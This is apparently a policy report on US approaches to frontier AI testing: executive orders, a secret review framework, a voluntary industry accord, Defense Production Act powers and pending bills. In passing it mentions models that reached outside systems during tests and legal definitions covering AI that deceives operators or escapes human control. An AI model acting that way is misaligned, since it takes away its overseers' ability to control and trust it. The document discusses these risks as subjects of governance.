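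The order counts its 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as a period before public release. This matters when comparing the order with the draft of May 2026, which asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also reported the change from 90 days to 30. The period also changed from a minimum to a maximum, so a developer could lend a model for a single day and still be within the order. But the public might get the model long after the government's 30 days end, because the order does not set how long trusted partners have it to themselves.

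Clause (c) is the disclaimer about compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits. The order offers developers little else in return for cooperating. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* pointed out that the order has no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that take part. The section also doesn't specify what should happen if a model does badly. That omission is less serious if the main purpose is to give defenders a head start, because the warning is useful whatever the developer decides.

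Critics attribute the order's mildness to lobbying. A Lawfare commentary called the May draft about as mild as a serious government response could be, and complained that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements over frontier AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described technology executives as able to delay or approve White House directives. If that is right, the flexibility that supporters praise lets officials change the rules as quickly in response to an executive's call as in response to changes in models.

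### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework on time, and reviewed it with companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials did not plan to publish the final version, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share those models with foreign governments.

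Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly. Several officials share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted "employees" as the developer's own. If so, the framework would address a risk that many earlier proposals missed, since companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

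The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it leaves out most of the leading Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He has a point, because a compulsory American law would also struggle to get a model from a Beijing laboratory before its release.

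Companies seem to be taking part. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government early access to a cyber model. But both releases came after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, so they are poor evidence that reputation alone persuades companies to take part. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that participants wanted to be in the government's "good graces", and the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

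### One agency, one secret standard

Critics of the executive approach most often attack its secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Nolan reported that smaller developers and those that publish their weights fear customers will come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval, under rules that only the largest companies have read.

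The most precise version of the objection concerns the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and both the developer and the government might be reassured by the result.

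Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that developers can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, until its score no longer means much. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this reason for keeping DualChem's questions away from the models. Foreign hackers might also learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials fear most. The director has to consult several other officials, and a wrong designation does limited harm to a developer, which can decline to lend the covered model.

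These replies justify keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without those criteria, a hospital that wants early access cannot tell whether it qualifies. Consultation is a weak check because the officials whom the director consults cannot overrule the decision.

The federation would keep the benchmark classified but have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. Their staff can already handle classified information, and the centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem possible without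 Congress, which helps the case for executive action. But the research centres already work for the agencies they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers.

Secrecy also weakens the pressure on companies to take part. In late August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A newspaper cannot easily accuse a company of avoiding federal testing if outsiders don't know which companies have been through it. The White House could fix this by publishing a list of participants and the dates of their reviews, without revealing any test questions.

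### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The September accord goes beyond the June order in some ways. It deals with biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones, and with a model's behaviour during training as well as before release. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control and audit:

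- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, and are supposed to stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

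The layers are meant to back each other up. If engineers overlook a fault in the controls, the internal team or the auditor may find it, and a manager who wants to ignore the finding has to answer to the board. This arrangement could work reasonably well if a company's directors want to hear bad news, but the accord has no penalty for companies whose directors don't. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard noted, so each company can choose its own. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

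For two months the administration did not say how it would monitor the promises, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, which the White House published and CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

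As of 5 December, two days after the meeting, no company appears to have announced that it had reached any of these milestones. Outsiders will be able to check some of them, such as whether a company has named an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge the quality of the internal standards, because the accord does not require companies to publish the standards or the auditors' findings.

Critics therefore say that nobody can enforce the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner report in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that an unnamed commission official suggested this to the *Washington Post* about the voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023. Those pledges were broadly worded and had no deadlines. The accord now has some deadlines,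 so a breach would be easier to prove. But Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy, and a case against a signatory would embarrass the president who called for self-policing. State attorneys general have more freedom to act and can bring similar cases under their own laws.

The companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards together creates a different legal problem. Competitors who agree on how to develop their products can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Supporters of executive action can point to the Defense Production Act, which, as Ball and Frazier mention in passing, allows the government to set up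 voluntary arrangements among companies that might otherwise violate antitrust law.

Supporters can also reply that companies will keep their promises to avoid something stricter, the reason Ball and Frazier gave. That pressure should grow when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but it will be weaker if the companies are confident that Trump would veto a mandate.

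## The case for mandatory testing under existing federal laws

A presidential veto can block a new mandate, but it has no effect on existing statutes. Several of these let the executive branch demand information from companies, direct what they produce or restrict what they sell. Supporters of compulsory testing who expect deadlock in Congress want a president to use these powers now, even if they cover only part of the problem. The Biden administration did so in an October 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump later revoked the order, but the act didn't change.

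### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the act soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could make industry produce what the war required. Three of its original seven titles remain. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the rest lapse, including powers over labour disputes and real estate loans, and the power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had found too cumbersome in 1952.

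The act's powers exist to serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has widened several times. It now covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A model that can break into a power grid's control systems clearly matters to infrastructure protection, so supporters have little trouble connecting frontier AI with the act's purposes, but it is harder to find a power in the act that covers testing.

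Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used it to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. Title I also appears to let the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but no administration has used that power since the end of the Cold War. The Institute for Law & AI described how the Commerce Department might turn Title I into a rough licensing system, by allocating scarce AI chips only to developers that meet safety conditions or by ordering other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thought this unlikely because it would be a far more aggressive use of Title I than any before. A president might do better with a paid, priority order for access to a model for testing. A court would then have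 to decide whether giving that access counts as providing a service.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of things the country needs for its defence. On 22 October 2026 Trump used it to make federal money available for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The government could make testing a condition of similar support for AI, as it could with grants, but the requirement would reach only developers that want the money.

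Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to approve voluntary agreements among companies, with protection from antitrust suits. The Trump administration invoked this power in June 2026 for munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that AI developers could use such an agreement to adopt common safety standards, or even to limit how fast their training runs grow. Biden's order relied mainly on section 705 of the same title, which contains the power to compel information.

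### The power to demand information

Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. The government can require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and property. A company doesn't have to be a defence contractor to receive a demand. But the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence.

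A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey industries. That delegation remains in force even though Biden's AI order was revoked, so the bureau could probably send AI developers a questionnaire without a new order from the president.

Someone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the pressure to comply comes from the court order and the risk of prosecution. H.R. 7688, a bill to renew and amend the act, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

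The statute also gives companies some protection. Before demanding information, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure no agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose its information unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

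The bureau has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of July 2024, the bureau had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that using the section in peacetime to collect data on industry would intrude on business owners and their employees. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it suggests how unusual the Biden administration's plan was.

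### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

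The Secretary had to require the following information:

- Developers had to report current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers.
- They had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they kept the weights secure.
- They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what they had done to make the model safer.
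- Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The third item comes closest to mandatory testing, but the order required only reports. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer had to report the result and any safeguards it had added, and could then release the model without government approval.

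Biden's order did not clearly require developers to run the tests. Until NIST wrote the red-teaming guidance that the order called for, developers had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests could truthfully report that it had no results. Once the guidance existed, developers had to report how their models performed in tests based on it, which presupposed those tests but did not expressly require them. To require testing under section 705, a president would have to go further than Biden did and argue that a power to obtain information includes a power to make companies produce it by running tests.

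### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The order left it to the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

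Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) would therefore need about:

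6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

Its developer would have to report it. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable. A developer could also fall below the threshold by training the same model more efficiently. The advantage of counting operations is that a company can estimate the total before training starts, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. Trump's June 2026 order, which uses a score on a cyber benchmark, avoids the first problem but can identify a model only once it can be tested.

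For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The order covered computing clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip at the time. Running at its maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, it would take about a month. The government could therefore use reports on clusters to identify who was able to train a very large model, even if the developer had not mentioned a training run.

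### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department started collecting reports before it published any rule. In January 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the effort as a survey requiring companies to report each new large language model they trained, along with the safety data. By July the department had released almost no details, and no company had sued.

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would tell the bureau about any training runs above 10^26 operations and any clusters above 10^20 operations per second that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and companies would have 30 days to answer. It expected no more than 15 companies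 to meet the thresholds. The proposal kept the main limit of Biden's order, which was that companies had to answer questions but did not need permission to release anything.

Business groups and free-market policy institutes objected that section 705 was meant for studying the defence industry, and that Congress had never agreed to continuing supervision of AI. They also said that quarterly reports would take up staff time, and that a government office holding details of every leading developer's security arrangements would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The spying risk seems more serious, because at most 15 large companies would have to report and they could easily spare the staff. The government could reduce that risk by collecting less detail on security or by inspecting it on site.

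The bureau also proposed its rule at a bad time. The Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright* less than three months earlier, so the bureau could not count on a judge deferring to its reading of section 705. The Republican platform, adopted in July, promised to repeal Biden's order. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none appears to have followed. No court ruled on whether the act allowed the bureau to require the reports.

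### How far section 705 could reach

Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to support production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considered both arguments legally dubious. The institute seems right, because a duty to report test results does not restrict production, and section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency.

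The requirement that the information serve the administration of the act is a more serious obstacle. Biden's order tried to meet this requirement by describing the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for the national defence and critical infrastructure. On this reasoning, the armed forces and power companies increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know whether the supply is dependable, just as it would with steel or computer chips. That is a reasonable argument for asking whether a model has hidden faults or whether a foreign spy could steal its weights, but a weaker one for asking whether a member of the public could use the model to make a pathogen. For that question, the government would have to rely on the broad definition of national defence, which includes homeland security.

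The open-ended duty to report was also new. Earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a particular time, while Biden's order required information "on an ongoing basis". Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government may ask, so an objection to ongoing reporting would rest mainly on past practice. But the Supreme Court gave weight to past practice when it ruled on Trump's tariffs, and a challenger would surely point that out. A president could reduce the risk by sending a new survey for each generation of models and stating its purpose each time.

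A demand for the model itself would be harder to defend. Ball and Frazier, who proposed voluntary testing instead, found no power in the act that neatly fits compelled disclosure of a model. They see Title VII as a set of provisions for administering the act, and say its information power is usually meant to find weak points in supply chains. Titles I and III grant stronger powers, but those are for getting things produced.

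A government lawyer could respond that section 705 expressly mentions inspecting property, that a model's weights are property, and that running test questions on the model is therefore a kind of inspection. This reading is reasonable, but testing a model for several weeks would be more like operating a factory's machines than looking at the factory. A sceptical judge could also cite the major questions doctrine to reject it. Inspection on the developer's own computers, with its engineers present, would be easier to defend than an order to hand over the weights.

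Section 705 does not let the government delay or block a release, however alarming the test results. But officials who know the results can use other powers, or warn the public within the confidentiality rules. Section 705 is therefore a sensible basis for compulsory reporting, a doubtful one for compulsory access, and no basis for licensing. Compulsory reporting alone would improve on voluntary agreements in one respect, because a developer could no longer keep bad results to itself.

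### Other laws in the 2024 survey

The Institute for Law & AI objected to building a complete licensing system on existing statutes partly on principle, arguing that presidents should almost never create such a far-reaching programme without Congress. For narrower measures, it estimated how likely the government was to use each law as of July 2024, when Biden was still in office.

| Law | What it allows | Likelihood of use, according to the Institute for Law & AI |
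|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Licences for some exports, including software and data | Already in use, further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad economic sanctions in an emergency | Already in use, further use possible |
| Conditions on federal funding | Safety requirements in contracts, and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission powers | Action against unfair or deceptive practices, and studies of industries | Possible for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
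| Atomic Energy Act | Control of secret data about nuclear weapons | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Punishment of people who knowingly help develop such weapons | Unlikely |

The laws near the bottom of the table show why breadth alone is not enough. Section 606(c) might let a president shut down a data centre during a national emergency, but that would be far too drastic a way to get a test result. The weapons laws punish people who knowingly help to make a weapon, and a developer that releases a general-purpose model usually doesn't know that it is helping to make one. In an extreme case, test results could give the developer that knowledge, which might discourage a cautious company from testing thoroughly.

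To study an industry, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. It could also order a developer to provide the evidence behind its public statements about safety, which would come fairly close to an audit. But the commission's job is to protect consumers and competition, so questions about military risks would fit poorly. Its current leadership has also shown little interest in using its powers this way.

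### Whether the act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. It most recently lapsed from October to November 2025. Congress then extended the act to 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it again to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

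Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the act again, to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The act was therefore still in force on 5 December, and Congress does not appear to have extended it further.

Government funding runs out on the same day, so an extension will probably be part of a larger spending bill. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to choose between full-year funding, another short extension and a mixture of the two. H.R. 7688 would renew the act until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by August. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats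 in January.

The wording of section 705 lets the president collect information for two years after the act ends, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the section among the provisions exempt from the act's expiry date. If the act lapses, a developer that receives a demand for information would therefore have good reason to challenge it in court. The section on voluntary agreements is exempt and would continue.

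## The case for a new federal statute

Supporters of a new statute want the government to ask Congress for the powers it needs over AI instead of looking for them in old laws. The Defense Production Act may lapse within days, and it is a doubtful legal basis for demanding access to a model. A law written for frontier models could specify who must submit to testing, who conducts the tests, and what happens after a bad result.

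### What Congress can do that a president cannot

A statutory duty survives a change of president. Biden's reporting requirement did not, and Trump could drop his voluntary framework at any time. Congress can also pay for an agency, set public criteria, name the court that hears appeals, impose fines, and create criminal offenses. Under Executive Order 14409, the criteria are secret and a developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

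Only Congress can provide money, create new penalties, or impose duties that no existing statute supports, which very probably include handing over a model for several weeks of testing. The rest doesn't always need a new statute. An agency with the right statute behind it can publish criteria and make fairly durable regulations, and the Administrative Procedure Act already lets companies challenge its final decisions.

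In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI bases the case for legislation on the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was justified, but objects that officials were caught by surprise, improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. Bullock expects security agencies to keep handling dangerous models case by case unless Congress legislates.

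Bullock also thinks the federal government needs practice regulating AI. If AI becomes a grave threat to national security within ten years, and possibly within two, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because no state has the staff or the constitutional role for it. An agency can't learn that work in a few months, so Congress should set one up before the need is urgent. This is a good reason to pass even a modest law early, provided that officials use the time well. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been sceptical of worries about AI safety.

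### Third Way's proposal for vetting before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centrist policy institute Third Way, proposes a law that would keep a frontier model off the market if it failed a safety review. The memo compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. The comparison fits new drugs and reactors but is looser for cars, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards.

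Under Sexton's plan, reviewers would have to decide whether each new frontier model is safe before it is released. They would consult the intelligence agencies and keep checking the model after release. People who defend critical infrastructure would get the model first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible.

Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private auditors as the reviewer, but sees drawbacks in both. CAISI could see classified information, and its role would be simple to understand. But government agencies can take years to act while developers release new models every few months, and a White House could use the power against companies it dislikes. Private auditors might be faster and harder to politicise, but developers would pay their fees. Either way, Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI. The memo puts CAISI's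 current budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million FedScoop reported.

Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto over releases, and argues that it has had one since the June order. The denial is hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps models that fail testing off the market, which is licensing by any ordinary definition. Officials would, however, have to follow published criteria and time limits, which they don't have to do now. A developer might well prefer that, even though it would face a review for every release.

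### The FRONTIER Act

No bill now in Congress goes quite that far. The most detailed is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It gives developers more duties as they get bigger:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
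- **Large frontier developers** have also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do.
- **Very large frontier developers** have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also retain an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a licence from the Commerce Department.

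The licensed auditor has a harder job than the yearly one. Because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly, the licensed auditor judges whether the plan and the precautions are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. It reports to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, so the developer can't soften the report first. A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. That would be a serious penalty for a company that only just counts as very large, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but a company with ten or twenty times that revenue might accept it as a business expense.

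"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test for a safety law, because a model that speeds up cancer research could pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful model to fail. The bill has no method for weighing new drugs against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so the Commerce Department would have to devise one when it writes the rules for auditors.

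Catastrophic risk is defined more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

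If such a risk is "imminent", the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, even during its development. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both if there is no time. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator can go to prison for up to ten years.

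Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it can challenge a provisional order only if it has a constitutional claim. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, puts the June suspension of Anthropic's models at nearly three weeks. A suspension of that length could begin and end under the Act without a judge reviewing the evidence. The developer would at least get written reasons, and the government would have to justify the suspension at the hearing. That is better than what Anthropic had, but court review is a weaker protection than supporters of a statute tend to suggest.

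The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under Jackson's opinion in the steel case, a president who used export controls for that purpose would be acting against the will of Congress. But an official could avoid the clause by citing a different ground, such as keeping the model away from foreign spies, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

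### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 45-section discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The draft let auditors examine almost anything, but it was unclear what would happen if they found a developer's precautions inadequate. The emergency orders in July's FRONTIER Act partly address that complaint, but a developer still has no express duty to carry out an auditor's recommendations. It must reply to them within 14 days, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether the reply is adequate.

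The FRONTIER Act drops some useful parts of the draft. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, moved the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing auditors. The Act gives that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, and provides no money for it beyond fees that cover the cost of registering developers. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, would authorise only $20 million a year. Supporters of a statute rightly point out that only Congress can fund an agency, but their leading bill provides almost no funding.

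The draft also protected employees who report violations of federal law. Bullock thought this protection was too weak because a company might create a serious danger without breaking any law. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

### Government testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) want the government to do the testing itself. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a programme that tests advanced AI systems, partly in classified settings and with methods at least as tough as those real attackers would use.

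The bill covers anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, however small the company. Developers must take part and hand over what the department asks for, which may include code, training data and weights. The bill prohibits releasing a system without meeting these duties and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill stops short of licensing because it sets no standard that a system must pass. A developer complies by taking part in the programme and supplying the required information. If the tests go badly, the department sends the developer a formal report on the risks, but nothing in the bill then forbids the release. The department must also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, with options ranging from licensing rules to nationalisation. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The bill is best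 understood as a way to collect evidence for a later, stricter law.

The department would look for a much wider range of dangers than the FRONTIER Act covers. An "adverse AI incident" could be a threat to infrastructure, an attempt by a system to deceive its operators, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Testing a model for its effect on wages before anyone has used it would be very difficult, and the department might do better not to try.

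### Drafts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Senate

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an outline published on 2 June, would also make government testing compulsory. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a fixed deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits and regular measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI development.

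OpenAI presents the proposal as democratic, arguing that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances. The proposal also suits developers, because no model would have to wait past the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, notes that the company published the blueprint in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

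Under Anthropic's proposal, the draft AEGIS Act, a judge would decide whether to halt a model. CNA reported in October, citing Politico, that company representatives had quietly pitched the draft to lawmakers. Developers would test their models, disclose the findings and hire outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

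Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal body could suspend a model. The company has an obvious interest in that rule after June, though the rule would protect its competitors equally. The draft turns the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

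Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters reported in September. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The Secretary of Commerce might also get the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

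The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the aim was to prevent biological or nuclear catastrophes. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so all these terms come from people who had seen or heard of a draft.

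The AI Kill Switch Act, as its title suggests, is about shutting AI systems down. Congress would still have to decide who examines a model beforehand.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or audits | What triggers a halt | Who may order it | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Outside auditors for large developers, plus licensed ones for the largest | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Displaces rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
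| June discussion draft | Similar models, with a minimum revenue | Auditors licensed by CAISI | None clearly stated | Nobody clearly named | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years |
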